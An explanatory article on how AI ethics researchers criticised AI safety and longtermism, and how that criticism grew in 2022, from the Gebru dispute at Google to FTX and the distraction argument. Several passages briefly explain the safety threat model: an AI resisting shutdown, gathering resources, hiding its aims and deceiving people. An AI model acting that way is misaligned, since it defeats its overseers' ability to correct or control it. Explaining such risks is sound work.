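# Criticism of AI safety and longtermism from AI ethics researchers, and its growth in 2022

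## Who are AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers?

AI ethics researchers study harms that AI systems cause now, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of the low-paid workers behind the systems. AI safety researchers study how to keep far more capable future systems from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. Both groups think that technology companies take their responsibilities too lightly, but some of the best-known critics of AI safety come from AI ethics. Their criticism drew wide notice in 2022 and extends to effective altruism, a movement that is a major source of money and people for AI safety, and to longtermism, a philosophical view that many in the movement hold.

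### What the two fields study

The boundary between AI ethics and AI safety is loose. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Häggström, a mathematician who places his own work mainly on the safety side, calls the difference mostly one of emphasis. Bias in facial analysis is a typical AI ethics problem. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in *Gender Shades* (2018) that commercial software erred on darker-skinned women as much as 35% of the time, while it made almost no mistakes on white men. Seeing why this matters doesn't require a theory of the future. If a police force buys software with error rates like these, the mistakes will fall mostly on one group.

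A typical problem in AI safety is how to make sure that people can switch off a very capable system. The system cannot reach its goal once it is off, so preventing the shutdown is a useful step towards almost any goal. The same reasoning applies to gathering resources and to hiding its aims until nobody can stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others add that a highly intelligent system could have nearly any goal, including ones that leave no room for human welfare. Häggström admits that this argument is not proven as a theorem is, but he thinks it has survived enough scrutiny for people to act on it. Work on giving AI systems goals that fit human values is called alignment.

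Safety researchers call this danger an existential risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". A nuclear war that killed billions would not meet this definition if civilisation later recovered.

Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and one of their basic claims is that a person's welfare counts the same wherever the person lives. Longtermists make a similar claim about when the person lives. William MacAskill, who coined the word "longtermism" with Ord around 2017, defines it as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is *a* key moral priority; strong longtermism holds that it is *the* key priority. The argument rests largely on how many people may live in the future. Ord concludes that humanity should start by spending more on protecting its future than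 it spends on ice cream.

People often hold these views together, but they do not have to. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a decade or two can worry about its effects on people alive today without considering the far future.

### Separate beginnings

AI ethics grew out of older research on the social effects of algorithms. According to Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues' *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), it gathered pace once systems in everyday use produced harms that people could document. In February 2018, a series of workshops on fairness in machine learning became a conference, held at New York University's law school. ACM FAccT's *Press Release* (2018) said over 450 people would attend, from computer science, the social sciences and law. The first contributed paper in the proceedings, PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018), is about discrimination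 in targeted online advertising, which illustrates the kind of work the field does. The organisers renamed the conference from FAT\* to FAccT in 2020.

AI safety has different origins, which Bo and colleagues trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 writing on AI as a global risk and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Both dealt with machines that did not yet exist. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, brought the subject closer to ordinary engineering. One problem it covered was how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when that would let it clean faster.

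As early as October 2016, Baum (2016) reported that many people in AI had reacted badly to talk of superintelligence. He quoted Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, who called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Crawford was making the distraction argument, the claim that attention to existential risk takes attention, money or political will from present harms.

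In 2018 at least one major venue treated AI ethics and AI safety as a single subject, which complicates the account of them as two separate lineages. The other conference that scholars usually assign to AI ethics, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), first met that year in New Orleans, in the same month as FAT\*. According to AIES's *Program Guide* (2018), its sponsors included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute, both from the existential-risk side, alongside IBM and DeepMind's ethics group. It opened with a public panel on the consequences of superhuman intelligence, and AIES's *Panels* listed "value alignment" next to bias and job losses as concerns of the same kind.

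### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

The critics owe much of their public standing to a dispute inside Google that was not directly about existential risk. Gebru led the company's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020, Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, drafted a paper with four others about large language models, systems that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict which words come next. Most of the six worked at Google.

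In the published version of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. They cited an earlier estimate that one especially energy-intensive training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. They pointed out that the people climate change hits first, such as those in the Maldives, rarely get a model in their own language. They also argued that text from the internet over-represents the views of those who dominate it, and that a large enough collection cannot be documented afterwards, which leaves people harmed by the system without recourse. They proposed budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much data as that budget covers.

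"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its description of a language model as a system that strings together sequences of words according to how they combined in the training text, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning themselves, as people do with fluent language, so they are apt to trust text for which nobody is accountable. The paper gives the example of a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Software translated the post into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him.

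Two of the paper's arguments reappear in the later dispute with AI safety. Bender and colleagues objected to the race for scale because researchers who chase benchmark scores with ever larger models are not doing more useful work. Crawford's objection to the focus on superintelligence is similar. The paper also claims that these systems have no understanding, and anyone who accepts this has less reason to fear that later systems will outwit humanity. Häggström disagrees, because he sees intelligent behaviour in GPT-4 despite its mistakes.

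Google's managers told Gebru in November 2020 to retract the paper. In an email to colleagues, published in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, she wrote that she had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers and had told the public-relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it. She said her manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she was not allowed to know who had written them. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the team had shared the paper a day before its deadline, when the company required two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. His second point looks weak, because MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found 128 references in the draft and some discussion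 of that work. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review.

On 2 December 2020 Gebru announced that Google had forced her out. She says the company fired her, while Google says she resigned, though their accounts of the events are similar. Dean wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone consulted about the paper, and had said that otherwise she would leave and work on an end date. Gebru told Bloomberg, in an account carried by Fortune (2020), that she had told a vice-president she would resign after a transition period if the company did not address her concerns. Google refused the conditions and ended her employment immediately, also citing her email to colleagues. The two sides still dispute whether a conditional offer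 to leave later amounts to an immediate resignation. "Resigned" seems a poor description because Google chose the date, though "fired" on its own leaves out her offer.

More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 outsiders signed a protest letter within days. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to staff for the doubts Gebru's departure had raised, in a memo quoted by SiliconANGLE (2021). In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, accusing her of taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. According to a source in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), she had tried to search corporate correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's claims of discrimination. The two accounts could describe the same act. The paper was published at FAccT that March under four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

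A year to the day after her exit, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from funders including the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) presents the institute as a place for research free of the big technology companies, and quotes her complaint that people have "elevated" AI "to a superhuman level" and come to think it inevitable. According to TIME, some of DAIR's work is about the badly paid workers in insecure jobs that the industry depends on.

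This history colours the later dispute, because the critics could point to two leaders of an ethics team who had lost their jobs after a fight over research into their employer's own products. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports the resulting complaint that companies that punished people for raising present harms now invest heavily in the concerns of AI safety, or at least profess to share them. The complaint gives reason to distrust the companies, but what Google did in 2020 is not evidence about whether advanced AI could escape human control.

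### Why the labels are contested

Until shortly before he took leave in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. That November, he told an audience he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström quotes the remark but thinks it overstated. It was reasonable for an outsider to confuse the two fields, because their names describe them badly. People in both fields have objected to the names.

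Many authors used to speak of "near-term" and "long-term" issues. Bristow and colleagues point out that "near-term" is inaccurate, since discrimination is not going to end soon, and that it can belittle people who care about such issues by implying they are short-sighted. "Long-term" makes the other group sound far-sighted. Häggström wants to drop both terms because transformative AI may arrive this decade, which makes "long-term" an odd name for it. In 2020 the most careful forecast available put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates were under ten years.

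The word "safety" causes more resentment. If it covers only extinction, it excludes harms such as a wrongful arrest based on an AI system's faulty match. "Alignment" can become a euphemism, as when somebody calls a biased loan decision "misaligned". "Ethics" is also an imprecise label, because effective altruism and longtermism are positions in moral philosophy, and a duty to future generations is as much an ethical question as fairness in hiring.

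AI ethics and AI safety researchers differ in more than name. Bristow and colleagues suggest that the root of their disagreement is arguably the probability of AI that people cannot control, which people in AI ethics tend to regard as negligible for the foreseeable future and people in AI safety as likely if the technology keeps advancing. This leads to other disagreements, including over how urgent the matter is and who should get funding. Two people who agree on the probability could still disagree if one wants to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the other gives priority to those who are already worst off.

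There is plenty of common ground too. Both groups blame competitive pressure and weak accountability for what goes wrong, and they support many of the same rules. Some researchers belong to both, or to neither. Bo and colleagues, who surveyed 93 researchers for their study, found the two labels too coarse to sort them by and used four categories: 32 called their main area technical, 26 sociotechnical, 25 governance and 10 normative. (The two literatures have nonetheless developed largely in parallel.)

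### Attempts to connect the fields before 2022

Several scholars tried to reconcile the two groups well before their split received news coverage. Baum (2018) described "presentist" and "futurist" factions in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* and argued that their dispute was the wrong thing to focus on.

The best-known attempt to bridge the two communities is a two-page comment by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They described two seemingly separate communities, one focused on problems such as privacy and algorithmic bias and the other on less certain dangers such as superhuman AI, and called the perceived disconnect a mistake. They argued that each community has a self-interested reason to read the other's work. Policies and collaborations that people set up now for today's problems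 may affect how later, larger ones turn out, so those who worry about the long term should care about them. Those who work on present problems could use the other community's forecasting and contingency planning. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from legal theory, in which people support the same policy without agreeing on the reasons for it.

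Baum worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Two of these three proposals for reconciliation therefore came at least partly from people who worked on catastrophic risk, which may be one reason an AI ethics researcher could read them as an invitation to join somebody else's project.

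## What happened in 2022, and did the criticism grow?

Criticism of longtermism and AI safety was easier to find at the end of 2022 than two years earlier. It had begun before 2022, and some of the first critics to attract attention had worked on existential risk themselves. Some critics attacked longtermism as a moral philosophy, while others attacked technology companies for exaggerating what their chatbots could do. At the end of November, Gebru combined both criticisms in an essay for Wired.

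### Torres's essays of 2021

In July 2021 Émile Torres, an intellectual historian, wrote *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* for Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine. Torres had once been a longtermist and, for some months, a visiting researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The essay starts from a remark by Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the centre, that climate change would not be an existential risk without a "runaway scenario", in which warming keeps causing more warming. Torres traced the remark to longtermism, which the essay describes as an immensely dangerous ideology that resembles a religion.

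Torres also accused longtermists of punishing dissent. Torres wrote that three colleagues had pulled out of joint work because longtermists pressured them after Torres self-published a short critique. The philosopher Simon Knutsson had also reported fearing for his safety after criticising people in the movement. The account of the three colleagues comes only from Torres, but two other researchers made a related complaint before the end of the year.

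On 24 October 2021 a user of the discussion site MetaFilter posted a link to Torres's second essay, *Against longtermism*, which had been published in the online magazine Aeon. The heading of the post was *mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life*, a phrase Bostrom had once used to describe the worst disasters in history. In the essay, Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today" and said that few people outside elite universities and Silicon Valley had heard of it.

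Longtermists replied that Torres misdescribed their view and overlooked how much they disagree with one another, though one granted that some of the issues deserved more discussion. Another objected to how Torres used Tallinn's remark. Torres quotes Tallinn's exception for runaway warming, but soon afterwards asks why Tallinn thinks climate change isn't an existential risk, as if he had made no exception. The complaint about the wording is fair, but it does less damage to the argument. Torres also explains that scientists think runaway warming is unlikely, so Tallinn conceded little by making the exception.

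### "Democratising Risk" and the fear of losing funding

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a more academic critique, followed on 28 December 2021. Cremer and Kemp considered the study of possible global catastrophes vital, so they were not making the distraction argument. They argued that the existing ways of studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford.

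Cremer and Kemp argued that what they called the "techno-utopian approach" had dominated the field since its beginnings. This approach relies on longtermism and on utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare. Researchers who take it define an existential risk partly by their own idea of a good future. Ord's definition, for example, requires someone to decide what humanity's "longterm potential" is before anyone can say what would destroy it. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that most people do not share the moral outlook behind such definitions, so they considered it a poor basis for a field that concerns all of humanity.

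They also worried about how governments or others might use the field's conclusions. If officials believe humanity's survival is at stake, they may treat the matter as a security emergency and take exceptional measures they could not otherwise justify. Cremer and Kemp therefore wanted the field to make its policy recommendations more democratic and to recruit a wider range of people. They also proposed studying what could cause extinction separately from the ethical questions of how bad extinction would be and what kind of society is worth having. People who disagree about whether humanity should settle other planets could then still work together on pandemic risk.

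Cremer described in a public post how hard it had been to publish the paper. The paper was on its 28th version, and about 20 people had reviewed it, around half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. She said that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Senior scholars had told them privately that researchers who criticised central figures in effective altruism could lose their funding from the movement, for instance from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. Some of these scholars tried to stop the paper from coming out. Some reviewers denied that a techno-utopian approach existed, or said that if it did, it was not dominant.

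This is good evidence that some people in the field were afraid, but weak evidence that funders would have punished anyone. Cremer said she and Kemp did not know whether the fears were warranted. They also thanked the many effective altruists who had judged the paper on its arguments and helped improve it. MacAskill replied publicly that he was sorry to hear what they had gone through, and offered to fund or otherwise encourage detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. But he was only one prominent person, and other funders might have acted differently. People may also keep quiet about their doubts even if no funder ever retaliates.

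Cremer and Kemp's paper eventually appeared in September 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, so the resistance they met did not keep their argument out of the field's own literature.

### The LaMDA episode

The events of spring 2022 concerned language models more than the far future. In April, Steven Johnson wrote about them for the New York Times Magazine, and Bender responded with the essay "On NYT Magazine: Resist the Urge to be Impressed". She and her co-authors had already warned in "Stochastic Parrots" that people supply the meaning when they read a model's fluent text.

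Over the weekend of 11 June, the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had concluded that LaMDA, a chatbot he was working on, was sentient, meaning that it could feel. By Monday, Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn had collected reactions from AI researchers, almost all of whom thought Lemoine was wrong (Kahn, 2022, *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’ is ridiculous*). Gary Marcus, a psychologist and a leading critic of current AI methods, called the claim "nonsense on stilts". He said it was no surprise that LaMDA could imitate people well, since it had learned from transcripts of human dialogue. Google put Lemoine on paid leave and accused him of leaking confidential information and of trying to hire a lawyer to represent the chatbot.

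The researchers agreed about LaMDA but disagreed about who had misled Lemoine. Miles Brundage, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, called the case a "wake-up call" about how readily people confuse creativity, intelligence and consciousness, but he did not think OpenAI's own statements had added to the confusion. Bender replied sarcastically that somebody at a company claiming progress towards "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system roughly as capable as a person across many tasks) apparently saw no connection between such claims and people's belief in sentient chatbots. She had some grounds for this, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had tweeted in February that the large language models of the day "may be slightly conscious".

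Gebru and Mitchell responded in the Washington Post on 17 June. According to AlterNet's *These former Google researchers warned about the limits of artificial intelligence* (2022), they wrote that Lemoine's claim had not surprised them, because it was what they had warned of in 2020, shortly before Google dismissed them. Lemoine's case gives their warning some support. He was a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, and if he could make the mistake, members of the public presumably could too. But this was one case, and nearly all the researchers who commented disagreed with him, so it doesn't show how common the mistake was.

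Many AI ethicists concluded from it that companies should always make clear to people that they are talking to software. They had demanded this since 2018, when Google demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that phoned a restaurant and booked a table, saying "um" and "hmm" in the right places. The person who answered did not know that the caller was a machine.

Other commentators used the episode to make the distraction argument about sentience instead of extinction. Malik (2022), in *Fantasy fears and real issues*, wrote that there was plenty to worry about in AI, but that none of it had to do with sentience. He mentioned racial bias in facial recognition and arrests based on mistaken data. Vice's *Google’s AI Isn’t Sentient, But It Is Biased and Terrible* similarly complained about what had caught Silicon Valley's attention.

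Even Lemoine agreed with the critics on some points. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* summarised a blog post in which he compared his treatment with Google's dismissal of Gebru and Mitchell and said the company punished ethics researchers who spoke up. Google had fired him by the end of July. Fortune (2022) reported that he was no longer concerned with convincing the public that LaMDA could feel, but wanted people to know that it was prejudiced against some races and religions.

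Very little of this was criticism of AI safety. The case for existential risk depends on how capable a system is and what goals it has, and a machine that felt nothing could still resist being switched off. So someone could think Lemoine was ridiculous and still take the risk of extinction seriously. Bender's exchange with Brundage came closer to the later dispute, because she accused an AI company of feeding the fantasies that its own staff then worried about.

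The episode gave Bender, Gebru and Mitchell a bigger audience. Kahn thought the story might have received less attention if Google had not forced out Gebru and Mitchell, because their departures had made later suspensions and firings in the company's AI work more newsworthy. As another example, he cited Satrajit Chatterjee, a researcher who said Google had dismissed him after refusing to let him publish a critique of colleagues' work on chip design. Google said it had fired Chatterjee for cause.

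### August: a book launch and two hostile camps

Longtermism became a mainstream topic in August 2022, ten months after Torres complained that hardly anyone had heard of it. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* came out in the United States on 16 August. In the twelve days up to its publication, he wrote essays for the New York Times, the BBC and Foreign Affairs. The New Yorker profiled him, TIME ran a cover story about the book and effective altruism, and NPR covered his ideas.

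Much of this attention was friendly. Oliver Burkeman's review in the Guardian called the book the most inspiring he had read on ethical living. The philosopher Kieran Setiya praised it in the Boston Review but warned that "a moral arithmetic is only as good as its axioms".

Some reviews were also hostile. On 20 August, Torres asked in Salon whose future MacAskill had in mind, and whether it included indigenous peoples, the world's Muslims and the Global South. Six days later, Barton Swaim wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the book was full of truisms and bad analogies, and that MacAskill owed readers an apology. Swaim objected to the quality of MacAskill's thinking, so a count of hostile reviews would group him with Torres even though their criticisms were quite different.

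On 10 August, the same day as TIME's cover story, Vox published *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022), which introduced readers to AI ethics, AI safety and the division between them. Piper's example of bias was an algorithm that refuses women a credit limit it would grant to an equally qualified man. She also observed that the two groups were by then often working on similar problems, which makes their hostility harder to understand.

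*What future dangers might artificial intelligence introduce?*, published by the Genetic Literacy Project on 1 September 2022, reprints an extract from Piper's article in which she says the camps "sometimes stridently dislike each other" and summarises the distraction argument. The Center for Genetics and Society reposted the article's opening. Both organisations focus on genetics, so the quarrel had evidently begun to interest people well outside AI. Piper's article describes relations between the groups, but it is not evidence that the dislike had grown since the year before.

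In 2022, effective altruists held a contest with cash prizes for the best critiques of the movement's ideas and work. This suggests that the movement was more open to criticism than Torres had claimed, at least when the criticism came in a form its organisers had invited. But it doesn't show whether a researcher could safely attack a funder outside the contest, which Cremer and Kemp's colleagues had been afraid to do.

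Some critics were not interested in helping the movement to improve. In September Current Affairs' *Defective Altruism* (2022) called its philosophy repugnant and said that it had nothing to offer movements for global justice. Even the name came in for mockery, because it implies that everyone else's altruism is ineffective. (According to the article, an early placeholder was "Super Hardcore Do-Gooders".)

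### November: the collapse of FTX, and Gebru's essay

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's largest donors and had funded longtermist projects. Less than a year earlier, Cremer had urged the movement to rely less on technology billionaires and to protect whistle-blowers. Her concern about depending on a few rich donors now looked much more serious, including to people with no interest in the theory of existential risk, although she had not predicted what would happen at FTX.

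Around this time, Aaronson gave effective altruists at the University of Texas the AI safety lecture in which he joked that AI ethics and AI safety despise each other. In a post introducing the recording, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (Aaronson, 2022), he said that he had spoken straight after "the worst disaster" in the movement's history.

Aaronson answered another common criticism that month in *Reform AI Alignment*. He wrote that many people saw the field as little more than a modern religion, with prophets and a prophecy of the end times. He conceded some truth in this, but argued that AI differs from religion because technology advances whether or not anyone believes in it. He noted that systems such as LaMDA and the image generator DALL-E 2 had not existed two years before. This reply gives a reason to expect large changes from AI, but it does not show that AI will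 endanger humanity, and Aaronson did not claim that it did.

He extended the comparison by dividing his own side into "Orthodox" and "Reform" branches. In his description, the Orthodox worry almost entirely about an AI that deceives people while working to destroy them, and see little point in safety research on existing systems. Reform researchers like himself worry at least as much about people using AI as a weapon. They study existing systems because this is one of the few ways to find out which safety ideas work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who sided with the Orthodox, accepted four of Aaronson's eight contrasts as roughly right and called the rest unfair.

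In the comments on the post, one reader dismissed work on AI risk as a waste of time that benefited only the people with careers in it. Aaronson replied that OpenAI had already needed a safety team to stop its models from producing racist abuse, deepfakes and bad medical advice. An AI ethics researcher could have listed the same problems, so by late 2022 a critic of "AI safety" might have been attacking some work that AI ethics researchers would support.

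In mid-October, Gebru wrote with Adrienne Williams and Milagros Miceli in the magazine Noema about the exploited workers behind AI. She then turned to effective altruism in a Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022). It came out on 30 November, according to the notes to The Gray Area's episode *Is ethical AI possible?*. Gebru argued that the movement was steering AI research and causing companies to race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. The FTX scandal gave her a reason to write about it then. She noted that the scandal had brought effective altruism under scrutiny, but that people had written less about the movement's influence on AI.

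OpenAI released ChatGPT on the day Gebru's essay appeared. ChatGPT influenced much of the later argument about AI, but what critics wrote between January and November 2022 can't have been a reaction to it. The release may well have brought Gebru more readers, since many people who had never thought about language models were trying one within days.

### Were there more critics, or were they better known?

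There is fairly good evidence that the critics became more prominent in 2022. Torres went from self-publishing a critique to writing for Current Affairs, then Aeon, and then Salon during longtermism's biggest publicity campaign to date. Gebru criticised effective altruism in Wired. In May 2023, Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* said Torres had "recently become a prominent public critic". The magazine had published Torres's first major attack and clearly sympathised with it, so its opinion isn't independent, but it fits the sequence of events.

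Gebru's case is a little different because she was already famous. Her departure from Google had been international news in December 2020, but her target changed in 2022. In June she and Mitchell were still defending their earlier warnings about language models in the Washington Post, and by the end of November she was naming effective altruism as a cause of the problem. When an established critic takes up a new subject, opposition to a movement can become much more visible even though only one person has joined the opposition.

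It is unclear whether the number of critics grew in 2022, because nobody appears to have published a yearly count of people who criticise AI safety or longtermism, or of the articles they write. Torres, Bender, Gebru, Mitchell, Cremer and Kemp, the most prominent critics that year, had all published relevant criticism before 2022, so there is little sign of a large influx among well-known critics. Swaim was a more recent arrival, and there were surely others. But prominent critics are a poor guide to the total because they exclude everyone less well known.

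In *Media*, Bender lists her opinion pieces and press appearances, but she says the list was exhaustive only through November 2020, the month in which Google told Gebru to retract "Stochastic Parrots". The complete part of the list therefore ends as the period of most interest begins. An increase in entries after that could mean that more journalists were calling Bender, or only that she was choosing differently what to include.

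Search statistics wouldn't settle whether the criticism grew either. A rise in searches for "longtermism" in August 2022 could include people who had just read a glowing profile of MacAskill as well as people who had read Torres. A count of newspaper articles that mention the word would also mix favorable coverage with criticism. Counting critical posts on effective altruism's own websites would be worse, because the movement offered prizes for them during part of the year.

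Some critics also kept quiet. Cremer reported that many effective altruists had thanked her and Kemp in private, and that some who had reached the same conclusions asked not to be named. If such people began to speak publicly after August or after the collapse of FTX, the number of visible critics would have risen without anyone changing their mind. Their silence also means that the opposition in 2021 was larger than it looked.

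A useful count of the criticism would cover a fixed set of publications and begin before 2021. Someone would have to read each article and record what it attacked, to separate Swaim's review from Gebru's essay and exclude most of the writing on LaMDA. They would also have to compare the number of critical articles with the number of all articles on the subject. If 10 of 50 articles on longtermism were hostile one year and 40 of 200 the next, readers would see four times as much criticism, but the proportion of hostile articles would still be 20%.

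Without such a count, the safest conclusion is that the critics were reaching more people by the end of 2022, though their number may not have grown. Gebru thought that little had yet been written about effective altruism's role in AI. Häggström describes a "surge" of complaints that AI safety distracts from present harms, but dates it to the months after two open letters on the dangers of AI in spring 2023.

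## Does attention to extinction risk come at the expense of present harms?

The complaints that Häggström describes followed two public appeals. In March 2023, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people who study present harms responded with the distraction argument, which is an empirical claim. So far, the evidence suggests that reading about extinction does not make people care much less about present harms. There is far less evidence about the effects on funding and government priorities, where the critics have a better case.

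### The Nature editorial and Huw Price's reply

The argument predates these appeals. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in August 2022, worried that stories about superintelligence might draw attention away from pressing issues. One humanities scholar remarked that a scenario can be easy to talk about without posing the greatest risk. When the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and began to warn about AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute replied that experts had been warning of real and present risks for years.

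The most prominent version of this criticism was a June 2023 editorial in Nature, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that the spectre of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that talk of doomsday lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. It called for researchers who study AI's harms, and people from the communities most at risk, to have seats at the summit the British government was planning. As Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) objected, the editorial dismissed the risk of extinction without engaging with the case for it.

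The fullest reply came from the philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Nature and the machines*, he and Matthew Connelly had already called the editorial a "serious failure of judgement". Price (2023) argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100.

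Price then asked what level of risk would be acceptable from a technology that might kill everyone. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident for every 10 million flights, and he treats this as a crude upper limit. Anyone who wants to set aside the risk from AI therefore has to be extremely confident that it is negligible, and Price thinks Nature's editors can't have had the expertise to justify that confidence. One objection is that a rule like this would prohibit almost anything, since people can always imagine some minute chance of an enormous disaster. Price accepts this in general, but says it does not apply here because the probabilities AI scientists give are far from minute.

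This is a good answer to somebody who thinks that existential risk deserves no attention, but it doesn't show whether that attention comes at the expense of present harms. Price grants that time and money are finite, and recommends addressing both kinds of risk together. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a TIME article by two young safety researchers, Brauner and Chan, similarly suggested that work on current problems could help to prevent extinction. But some work will serve only one of the two purposes, so somebody will have to choose between them. If the risk of extinction is as high as Price's experts fear, moving some attention towards it would be sensible rather than a distraction. So even if the two camps had perfect data on where attention goes, they would still disagree about where it should go.

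### The premises of the argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to put the distraction argument into a form that people can check. They took the material from critics' articles and interviews, and arrived at this:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment; it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation; it leads companies to frame public debate around future risks; and it leads politicians to aim their legislation at future AI.
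2. If it has these effects, it distracts from real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion that attention to extinction risk distracts from present harms follows from the two premises. Swoboda and colleagues evaluate the first premise by asking whether each effect occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from efforts to address present harms.

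Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT's release is a simpler explanation for this, and also for why more people began to worry about extinction. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, though Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives were too, and usually played down risks. It is doubtful that AI companies talk mainly about the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, Pichai called the results "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. But this was one embarrassing incident, so it shows only that companies respond to present harms when their brand is at stake.

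As evidence about politicians, Swoboda and colleagues cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Newsom signed a law on the most advanced models in September 2025, and New York's governor signed another that year, so California is no longer an example of a state without a law on catastrophic risk. The new law did not replace the deepfake laws, so the legislature evidently had time for both.

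The second premise is weaker than the first. More investment could also pay for work on present harms, and a rule written for today's systems may also reduce later dangers. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there could be some distraction. A developer with one budget can't fully satisfy both someone worried about bias and someone worried about extinction. The first might want the developer to spend its effort removing prejudice and abuse from the training data, which the second might consider useless for preventing extinction.

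Swoboda and colleagues' version of the argument also makes the critics' task harder than it needs to be, because its second premise starts from all four effects together, when a critic could rely on just one. It also omits the simplest mechanism, which is that people and institutions can attend to only so much. An argument based on limited attention would hold even if Swoboda and colleagues were right about all four effects. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute (no relation to the Mitchell whom Google dismissed) seems to have had this in mind when she said in 2024 that the focus on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Nick Clegg of Meta made a similar complaint, so the argument also has supporters in the industry. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter,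 though the paper explains its reasoning openly enough for readers to judge it without knowing that.

### Less than before, a smaller share, or less than otherwise?

People who argue about distraction often mean different things by it. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on AI, all of it on present harms, and five years later spends $40 million a year, of which $15 million goes to present harms. Funding for present harms has risen, but its share has fallen from 100% to 37.5%. Whether worry about extinction reduced that funding depends on what the foundation would have spent otherwise. If it would have stayed at $10 million, work on present harms gets $5 million a year more. If it would have spent $40 million anyway, all of it on present harms, that work gets $25 million a year less.

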